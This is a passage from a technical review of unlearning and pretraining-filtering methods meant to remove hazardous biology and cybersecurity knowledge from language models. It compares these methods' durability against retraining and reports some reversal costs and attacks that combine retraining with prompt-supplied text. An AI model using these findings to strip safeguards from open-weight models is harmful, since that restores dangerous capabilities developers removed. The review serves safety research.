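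Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The loss then depends mainly on the minor components, so unlearning has to act on them. A developer can combine MCU with CIR, which filters the calculation of each weight change instead of changing the loss.

Xiao and colleagues tested the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B with filtered WMDP questions and Deeb and Roger's Years dataset. As in the CIR experiment, they retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the remaining 20%. In the table, "MLP loss" is Sondej and Yang's loss. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, followed by accuracy after retraining. Guessing would give 25%.

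| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP loss | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP loss with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP loss with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

CIR provided most of the resistance to relearning. MCU hardly helped on its own, but adding it to CIR further reduced how much the model relearned. With both methods, the biology score after retraining was close to chance. The cybersecurity score was still 6.6 points above chance, about a fifth of the original model's margin.

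Using both methods did little damage to the model's general abilities, so such damage does not explain the improvement. The loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1% in the two WMDP tests and by 1% in the Years test, and the MMLU score fell by at most slightly more than a point. Without CIR, the loss rose by 10% to 36%, and the unlearning was still less durable. When the researchers removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score returned to 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so the choice of directions also mattered. Adding MCU to CIR also reduced recovery in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

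The formula implies that resistance depends heavily on how long the model is retrained, and the paper's main text does not give that length. In the example above, retraining for a hundred times as many steps would reverse 95% of the change in the minor component as well. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that this wouldn't happen in practice, because the updates from different training examples tend to cancel out along minor components. Their main results do not test this by varying the length of retraining.

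### RepSelect: one filtered update

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) proposes a simpler method than CIR, which the same researchers developed earlier. They first train a small temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted knowledge or behavior, so that the unlearning update targets the right representations. They then add up the weight changes computed from the whole forget set, filter the total and apply it in a single update. They discard the add-on afterwards.

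The filter splits the total change into components and ranks them by size, $\lambda_i$. It weakens the 512 largest instead of deleting them, multiplying each by

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512. A component a hundred times larger than the smallest keeps 1% of its strength, while the smallest stays as it was. The researchers measured how much of a weight change falls within the 50 most prominent directions in the activations on hazardous text. For ordinary retraining the share was 34%, and for four other unlearning methods it was 33% to 41%. For RepSelect it was about 6%, so the changes it makes overlap much less with those that retraining makes.

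They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The forget sets covered three areas of knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and facts about real people) and two tendencies (helping with animal abuse and flattering the user). They stopped every method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved by a KL divergence of 0.01. They then retrained for 10 passes over similar material that excluded the test items, and recorded the highest score at any point.

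RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers at least four times as much as the best of five older methods in all 15 combinations of model and forget set, and at least ten times as much in half of them. For Llama and the biology forget set, the average probability of each token in a correct answer was 0.017 after unlearning and peaked at 0.033 during retraining. Sondej and colleagues also tried retraining designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works, but it recovered less than ordinary retraining, reaching 0.023.

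The comparison with older methods gives better evidence of RepSelect's resistance to retraining for tendencies than for knowledge. On Llama, NPO and RMU hardly unlearned any biology within the damage limit, so retraining had little to reverse. This shows that RepSelect is more selective, but not that it resists retraining better. For animal abuse, the older methods matched RepSelect until retraining completely undid their effect. RepSelect's own lasting effect was modest, however, and Llama's average probability rose from 0.128 to 0.178 with retraining.

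The researchers argue that small reductions compound over a long answer. If each token is 13% less probable, a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less probable ($0.87^{50}\approx 0.001$). The calculation is correct for one exact wording, but a harmful request can be answered in many ways, and the chance that the model gives any of these answers may fall far less.

### How strong the evidence for lasting unlearning is

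CIR has the best support of the three methods because another team has tested it. Xiao and colleagues confirmed that it resists retraining much better than the alternatives they tried, but they also measured a substantial recovery on cybersecurity. They tested CIR as a comparison for their own method, using the same model and much the same questions as CIR's developers, so this is a partial replication. The figures for MCU and RepSelect come only from their developers. Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods, but none of these three.

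The retraining in these tests was also modest. For biology, the RepSelect test used 282 short texts for 10 passes. The CIR test ran for 100 passes, but only on the WMDP facts set aside for retraining. Someone with a downloaded model could train for far longer and on much more text about the subject, including text that states the missing facts. No unlearning method can stop a model from relearning a fact that appears in the new training text, so the practical question is how much effort relearning takes.

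These methods are also particularly likely to pass the independent-facts test without removing anything, because CIR, MCU and RepSelect are designed to make changes specific to each fact. A low score after retraining could mean that the information is gone, or that each fact is suppressed separately, so training on other facts doesn't restore it. For invented facts, a comparison with a model that had never seen them could help distinguish these cases, but the RepSelect team avoided such facts because they may be unusually easy to unlearn.

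Even if the facts are gone, the unlearning covered only a few hundred of them, each supplied with a short sentence that stated it plainly. According to Sondej and Yang, making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Existing text collections for this purpose consist mostly of harmless material, so experts would have to write better ones, and publishing those would be a security risk.

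## Keeping removable material apart during training

CIR, MCU and RepSelect are all designed to change an already trained model in ways that affect the unwanted facts and little else. If ordinary training stores memorized and general material in the same weights, this may not be possible for everything a developer wants to remove. Several groups have therefore changed the training so that the unwanted material collects in a known part of the model, which the developer can later delete.

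### Ordinary stories and random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested whether some kinds of memorized text are harder to remove than others. They trained small models on simple children's stories, 20,000 of which appeared once and 100 of which appeared 128 times each. In a second version of the data, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They tried to delete the repeated material by switching off neurons, which they chose by pruning or by integrated gradients, one of the methods Chang and colleagues compared.

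Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings and poorly on the ordinary stories. Both methods also damaged the model's other predictions more when the target was an ordinary story. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that shuffled passages are usually harder to memorize than natural ones. A model has to store a random string separately, which makes the string harder to learn but easier to remove.

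Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a very simple linear network, that training does not reach the solution that keeps the memorized item separate. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features requires smaller weights than building new ones. They conclude that entanglement is inherent in current training methods. A proof for a linear network is not enough to establish that, and the OLMo edit did separate recitation from logical reasoning fairly well.

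### Memorization sinks

One remedy is to reserve some neurons and let the repeated documents update only those. When Ghosal and colleagues tried this, the model got worse in two ways. Its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated documents, which also contain useful examples of language. Switching off the reserved neurons also harmed predictions on new text, more so as training went on, because the rest of the model had learned with those neurons active and had come to depend on them.

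Their own method lets every document train the shared neurons, which make up 70% of each MLP in the small models. The other 30% form a pool of memorization sinks. Every document has an ID, and the ID determines which three-tenths of the pool are active whenever the model trains on that document:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_{u\in\text{shared}} n_u(x)\,w_u+\sum_{u\in S(\text{id})} n_u(x)\,w_u$$

Here $S(\text{id})$ is the document's set of sinks. There are far fewer sinks than documents, so many documents share each sink, in different combinations with other sinks. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks, leaving only the first sum.

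Memorized text collects in the sinks because of how models forget, though nothing in this formula forces it there. Suppose Shakespeare's first sonnet comes up every so often during training. Each time, the weights move towards reciting it, and in between, training on other text partly reverses the change. Any other document can disturb a shared neuron, but only about three in ten can disturb a given sink, so the sinks keep more of the sonnet. When it comes up again, the sinks already predict much of its wording, so the loss is low and the shared neurons change only slightly to learn it. But grammar helps with nearly every document, so the shared neurons keep learning it. And since each sink is off most of the time, the shared neurons can't come to rely on it.

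In the small models, with the sinks switched off, the loss on new stories was about the same as in an ordinary model. The loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so the shared neurons probably retained some memory of them.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Ordinary training made the loss on the repeated stories about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new text at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. These results are promising for a first attempt, but with up to half the gap remaining, a model could still recite a good deal of text. The researchers leave tests against determined extraction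 to future work.

The method also depends on recognizing copies of the same document. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong IDs, but much less well at 50%. Real training data contains many near-copies with different spacing or punctuation, and all near-copies of a document would need the same ID. Facts are harder to isolate, because a hundred documents that state a fact in different words have a hundred different IDs, and the fact gets reinforced in the shared neurons much as grammar does. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning IDs by topic instead, which would make their method more like gradient routing.

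### Sending one subject to its own weights

Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of training data may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a general technique with many variants. In the simplest, the change that example $i$ makes to a group of weights $\theta_k$ is

$$\Delta\theta_k=-\eta\,m_{ik}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\theta_k}$$

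where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $m_{ik}$ is 1 if the example may update that group and 0 if it may not. A developer who wants to remove a subject gives it a group of its own and deletes the group after training.

Someone who can label all the documents on a subject could leave them out of training, so routing is mainly useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues found that routed weights also learn related material that nobody has labeled, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they let the word "California" update only a single number in the activation vectors of several layers. The words most closely associated with that number came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Once one part of a model predicts something well, it also helps predict similar text, which leaves less error for the other parts to learn from.

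They then tried to remove stories that mention forests or trees from a model with 28 million weights. When they labeled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the material than leaving the labeled stories out of training did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When they labeled all of them, leaving the stories out was the most robust method.

Cloud and colleagues ran a test closer to hazardous knowledge on a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, then deleted the reserved neurons. The deletion at first harmed performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, so they repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text. After brief retraining on two biology documents, its perplexity was about 20% above the original model's on biology text and 3% above it on ordinary text.

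### SGTM: Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the MLP's neurons, and divide the training data into three kinds:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | Learn | Used, but do not change |
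| Labeled as something else | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabeled | Learn | Learn |

SGTM turns the reserved weights off for some of the text, so the model regularly trains without them. This probably explains why SGTM avoids most of the dependence that spoiled Ghosal's first attempt. If the labeling misses an unwanted document, that document falls into the last row and can update any weight. SGTM then relies on absorption to draw most of what the model learns from it into the reserved weights.

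To measure how well this works, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled and calculated

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Under filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is easy to separate from English, since most of its words are different. SGTM also slowed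 the learning of English, leaving the model about as good at English as one trained on 99%-filtered data was after 80% of its training.

Biology is harder to separate, and Shilov and colleagues tested it with more realistic labels. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier gave each article only one topic, so a medical article full of biology counted as medicine. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

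After the deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model given 1% of the computing power, while the filtered models matched one given 4% to 5%. On the neighboring subjects, SGTM's performance fell by the equivalent of 38% of the computing power, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general knowledge, SGTM lost the equivalent of 5%, while the filtered models improved because they had spent the freed training time on other articles.

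The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many steps as RMU to relearn biology, but many studies had already found RMU easy to reverse. SGTM's match with strict filtering is stronger evidence of removal. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of all the biology in the dataset, so the model was close to learning the subject again. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that were equally good at general text, it recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model. It improved faster at first, which they take as a sign that it had lost some of its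 biology only superficially.

They also tested a variant of routing closely resembling memorization sinks. It preserved general knowledge better than SGTM, but for the same loss of other knowledge, it removed less biology knowledge than SGTM or either filter. All these models were too small for meaningful WMDP scores, so the only evidence is how well they predict text.

Researchers have since used masked training to build test models in which they know where the information is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) plants invented personal details in chosen weights and checks whether unlearning methods change those weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the share of training that uses SGTM, from none to all, to produce models with different degrees of entanglement.

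### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Developers can also separate the material after training by distilling a model that has undergone unlearning. They train a new network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of the unlearned model, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that the student's starting weights matter. Their teacher had learned English but never Korean. One student already knew both languages, and the other began with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. But when the researchers then trained them on Korean, the first student learned quickly, while the second was about as slow as the teacher. Because the students' outputs had been nearly identical before this training, testing those outputs could not have shown which student still had Korean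 in its weights.

In practice, the teacher would be an unlearned model, which may still contain the unwanted knowledge. The student minimizes

$$L=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

which depends on the teacher's weights only through its probabilities. Knowledge that no longer affects those probabilities can't affect the loss, and a student with random weights has no copy of its own. If $Y$ is the unwanted information and $O$ stands for all the probabilities the teacher gives during distillation, then

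$$I(\theta_{\text{student}};Y)\le I(O;Y)$$

as long as the text used for distillation does not contain $Y$. Lee and colleagues used unlabeled pretraining text, which did contain it, so their students had some chance to learn it directly. A teacher can also pass on hints. If it still gives a suppressed answer a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, a student that copies it closely will do the same.

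The experiments applied three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient difference, to models with 100 million weights, aiming to remove either Korean or the ability to multiply and divide. After distillation, the students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weaker for RMU on arithmetic, where unlearning had also damaged the addition and subtraction the model was supposed to keep.

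Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a model again. To reduce this, the researchers start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the copy keeps 40% of each original weight, plus a little noise. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but distillation longer. At the strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing power, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

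The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The researchers blame the small amount of distillation text, equivalent to 0.015% of the model's original training data. They also set $\alpha$ to only 0.25, so the student was only partly damaged, with each weight keeping three-quarters of its original value. The results for students with entirely new weights come from the 100-million-weight models.

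### What a developer has to decide in advance

Memorization sinks don't require anyone to choose before training what to delete, but they work only on text that repeats, and someone has to match up the copies. SGTM works on a whole subject without needing repetition, but the developer must choose the subject before pretraining and label much of the text about it. If another subject later turns out to be dangerous, the model has no separate part for that subject that can be deleted.

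Distillation lets developers wait until after training to choose what to remove, and it needs few labels. But it requires most of a second training run, and it can work only as well as the unlearning before it, because the student will learn any of the knowledge that still appears in the teacher's answers. Many developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them the extra computation would be modest.

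Routing could also produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. With SGTM's standard settings, the full version performed only about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Looser masks raised this to 70%, but they also left more biology in the reduced version, which then matched an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computing power instead of 1%.

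### Larger models in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, adding a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At every size, a model without a given module performed much like one trained on filtered data, even after a short retraining on the removed subject. In a test at 800 million weights with only half the data labeled, the model without the modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. The model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the researchers don't know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation.

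Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate hazardous knowledge in much larger mixture-of-experts models that had already finished pretraining. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer and continued training with masks, so that text on hazardous subjects updated only the new experts. They then deleted those experts and used RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, the WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%.

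In at least one model, Intern-S2, RMU caused most of the drop in the biology score. Deleting the experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU lowered it further to 29.6%. The drop from RMU may well be suppression rather than removal.

Jin and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning largely preserves the low scores. After 250 million tokens, the Qwen model scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for one unlearned with RMU alone. But for this comparison they restored the new experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. A developer preparing a model for release could do the same. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, and any fine-tuning would act on the weights that RMU had altered. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about tamper resistance.

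*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to models with up to 32 billion weights, but it targets unwanted behaviors and routes them into add-ons to a frozen model.

### Working out what was cut out

Even if a developer deletes a fact perfectly, the model may still be able to infer it from other facts. Suppose the developer removes the fact that Marie Curie was Hélène Langevin-Joliot's grandmother. The model can still infer this if it retains the facts that Curie was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother and that Irène was Hélène's. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark built from networks of linked facts, measures this kind of inference separately from direct recall. Reasoning can't recover the exact wording of a memorized novel after it has been deleted.

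Cloud and colleagues raise the same problem for biology. General biology includes much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon, so a model might learn enough from harmless sources. They hope routing can remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering would, but accept that some loss of useful knowledge may be unavoidable. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a model could use the missing information if a user supplied it in a prompt.

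Nobody has measured how much of the deleted knowledge a strong reasoning model could rebuild. Roland and colleagues found that models without a subject predicted text about it less well than the full models did, and that this gap grew with model size, up to five billion weights. Better general ability did not make up for the missing documents at those sizes. But predicting the next word of a virology paper takes little deliberate reasoning, and models that can use thousands of tokens on a problem may recover much more.

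## Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

The SGTM and distillation experiments included models trained on filtered data, but those were too small to answer questions about hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens with or without text related to biological threats. The models trained without that text come close to the control that Deeb and Roger lacked for facts learned in pretraining.

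### How the filter chose what to leave out

The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, started with the scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They had a language model pick out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, which gave a list of 6,178. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.

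Filtering with a keyword list takes little compute but is imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data.

The strong filter skipped the classifier review and discarded every document the list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained a larger share of scientific papers. In that final phase, it discarded 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% under the strong filter. Other text replaced the discarded documents, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even the version that used the classifier throughout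 added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

Both filters err on the side of discarding too much, to avoid the missed documents that SGTM's reserved weights are meant to handle.

### How much of a WMDP score is knowledge

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the four answer choices without the question. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20. One of the models had a training cutoff before WMDP came out, so memorized answers can't explain its score.

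The researchers made two stricter sets of questions. One simply leaves out those 405. For the other, they show the model only the question $q$ and calculate how probable it finds each answer $a$, averaged over the answer's $|a|$ tokens:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Averaging keeps short answers from winning just because they have fewer tokens. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 beats a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2, even though the longer answer's total probability is only 0.1. This set has 1,076 questions because it excludes those that make no sense without the options.

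| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that three models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The filtered models scored about at chance when the answer options were hidden, but nine or ten points above chance when the options were visible, even on the 868 harder questions. Some of those questions may still contain clues, or the models may have learned some relevant biology from text that the filters kept. Extra practice with the multiple-choice format raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

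Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

These results also suggest that a score near 25% after unlearning can reflect more than lost knowledge. The strongly filtered model had very little relevant text to learn from, yet it scored 39.9% on the full set, while Zephyr scored 29.3% after RMU. The two models differ in many ways, but a model that had only lost the facts should still benefit from clues such as the length of the answers. Zephyr's low score suggests that RMU also disrupted the model's ability to handle the questions at all, as one might expect from a method that scrambles activations.

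### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be among the most durable safeguards for finished models. Like RMU, it works on activations and keeps them close to the original ones on harmless text. On hazardous text, it pushes

$$\cos(h,h_0)=\frac{h(t)\cdot h_0(t)}{\|h(t)\|\,\|h_0(t)\|}$$

towards zero, where $h_0$ and $h$ are the original and altered models' vectors, as in the formulas for RMU. This makes the new vector perpendicular to the old one, whereas RMU drives all such vectors towards a single point. Circuit breaking works by training small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone, so there was little reason to expect it to erase what they contain.

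The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model learns to withstand the disturbance.

Before any retraining, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models when the answer options were shown and slightly higher when they weren't. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included solved examples, while filtering held up better against prompts that a program had optimized to extract answers.

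### Retraining the filtered models

The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the papers in the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models stayed well below the unfiltered baseline throughout. The longest comparable test they found in earlier research ran for 3,000 steps.

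In another test, training the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, and the hazardous knowledge came back. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

The Wikipedia test is the better evidence that circuit breaking left the information in the weights. If the models had learned the answers from the articles, or had just become better at taking the test, the filtered models should have improved too. They didn't, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the circuit-broken models.

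This comparison covers only circuit breaking, with and without the adversarial training, not newer methods such as CIR and RepSelect. But more recent evidence also favors acting before or during pretraining. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for removing knowledge and coding skills from finished models, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. None of the methods met all three requirements: working after training, resisting attempts to restore the ability, and leaving related and unrelated skills intact.

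### Is slow relearning a sign that knowledge is missing?

A filtered model's slow relearning is not a reliable measure of how much hazardous knowledge it lacks, because two sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to further training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the *Deep Ignorance* models in equivalent forms, and the filtered model's disadvantage on the retraining questions disappeared. In another form, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had seen all the hazardous text.

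They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own. Their retraining runs were more than thirty times shorter than O'Brien's, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Even in its fastest-learning form, the filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered one on questions left out of the retraining, but that gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each. The objection doesn't affect the Wikipedia test, which depends on whether knowledge comes back without relevant text, not on how fast a model learns.

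Relearning speed also depends on what researchers measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights, then retrained them on medical papers. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. In *Deep Ignorance*, 300 million tokens were not enough for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one at answering questions. The studies differ in subject and model size, but the different measures probably explain much of the contrast. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it has to learn particular facts to answer questions about them reliably.

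Glarou and Jaggi found that the effect of filtering lasted longer if they also used some of the discarded documents for gradient ascent throughout pretraining. Their largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to recover the filtered knowledge, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the number only to 150,000. The general loss with gradient ascent was only 0.01 higher than in a model trained on everything, although gradient ascent usually damages finished models.

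*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a retraining run like the one in *Deep Ignorance* costs only about $50, and concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That is the cost of an attempt, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had still not caught up when the retraining ended. The estimates also apply only to someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect text to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

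### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked their models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking interferes with hazardous text whether it comes from the weights or the prompt.

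Using the two safeguards together protected against several kinds of attack better than using either alone. But no defense tested withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

This limitation matters more as models learn to search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text too, so the model would add less. But a model might still add a good deal by explaining and combining what it finds, which is one reason removing knowledge may not remove a capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks the knowledge may still be at a disadvantage even with a search tool. Its authors know of no study that has tested this directly in large models on complex, realistic tasks.

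O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information, much as Deeb and Roger trained models on wrong answers. They had a language model rewrite the papers in the biology forget set with either subtle or extreme errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that text full of biological terms helped the models exploit clues in the questions. The rewriting model also handled each document separately, so the errors probably contradicted one another instead of forming a coherent false belief.

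Filtering may also work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues compared two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of which another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. Filtering made little difference to how well the model resisted retraining, and it made the model more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behavior. They suggest that insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text.

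### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a smaller result in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained a medium-sized model from scratch. The model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data.

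That is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The share of this margin that filtering removed is

$$\frac{(33.7-25)-(30.8-25)}{33.7-25}=\frac{8.7-5.8}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could plausibly be between about 25% and 41%. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the margin on the full set of biology questions.

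Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy. But on the biology questions, the unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that anyone can get by choosing the longest answer, so it probably knew little hazardous material. The experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that knew much more. The researchers also didn't retrain the filtered model to see whether the effect lasted.

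The classifier that did best in their tests did not improve the filtering of real training data. They tested the classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose, and a large model following written instructions did best. When they used it to double-check a smaller, specially trained classifier's choices on real training data, the language model trained on the filtered data became slightly more accurate on the hazardous questions instead of less. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that labeled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than instructions do.

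### Larger models

Experiments suggest that filtering has a greater effect on larger models, at least up to a few billion weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on data from which they had removed either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens. Removing only tokens lets a mostly harmless article stay in the data without its medical passages. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing medical tokens reduced that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models with up to five billion weights.

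One worry about filtering is that a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognize questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained without medical tokens learned to do this better than an unfiltered model, but the one trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. How a developer filters the data therefore affects how well later safety training works.

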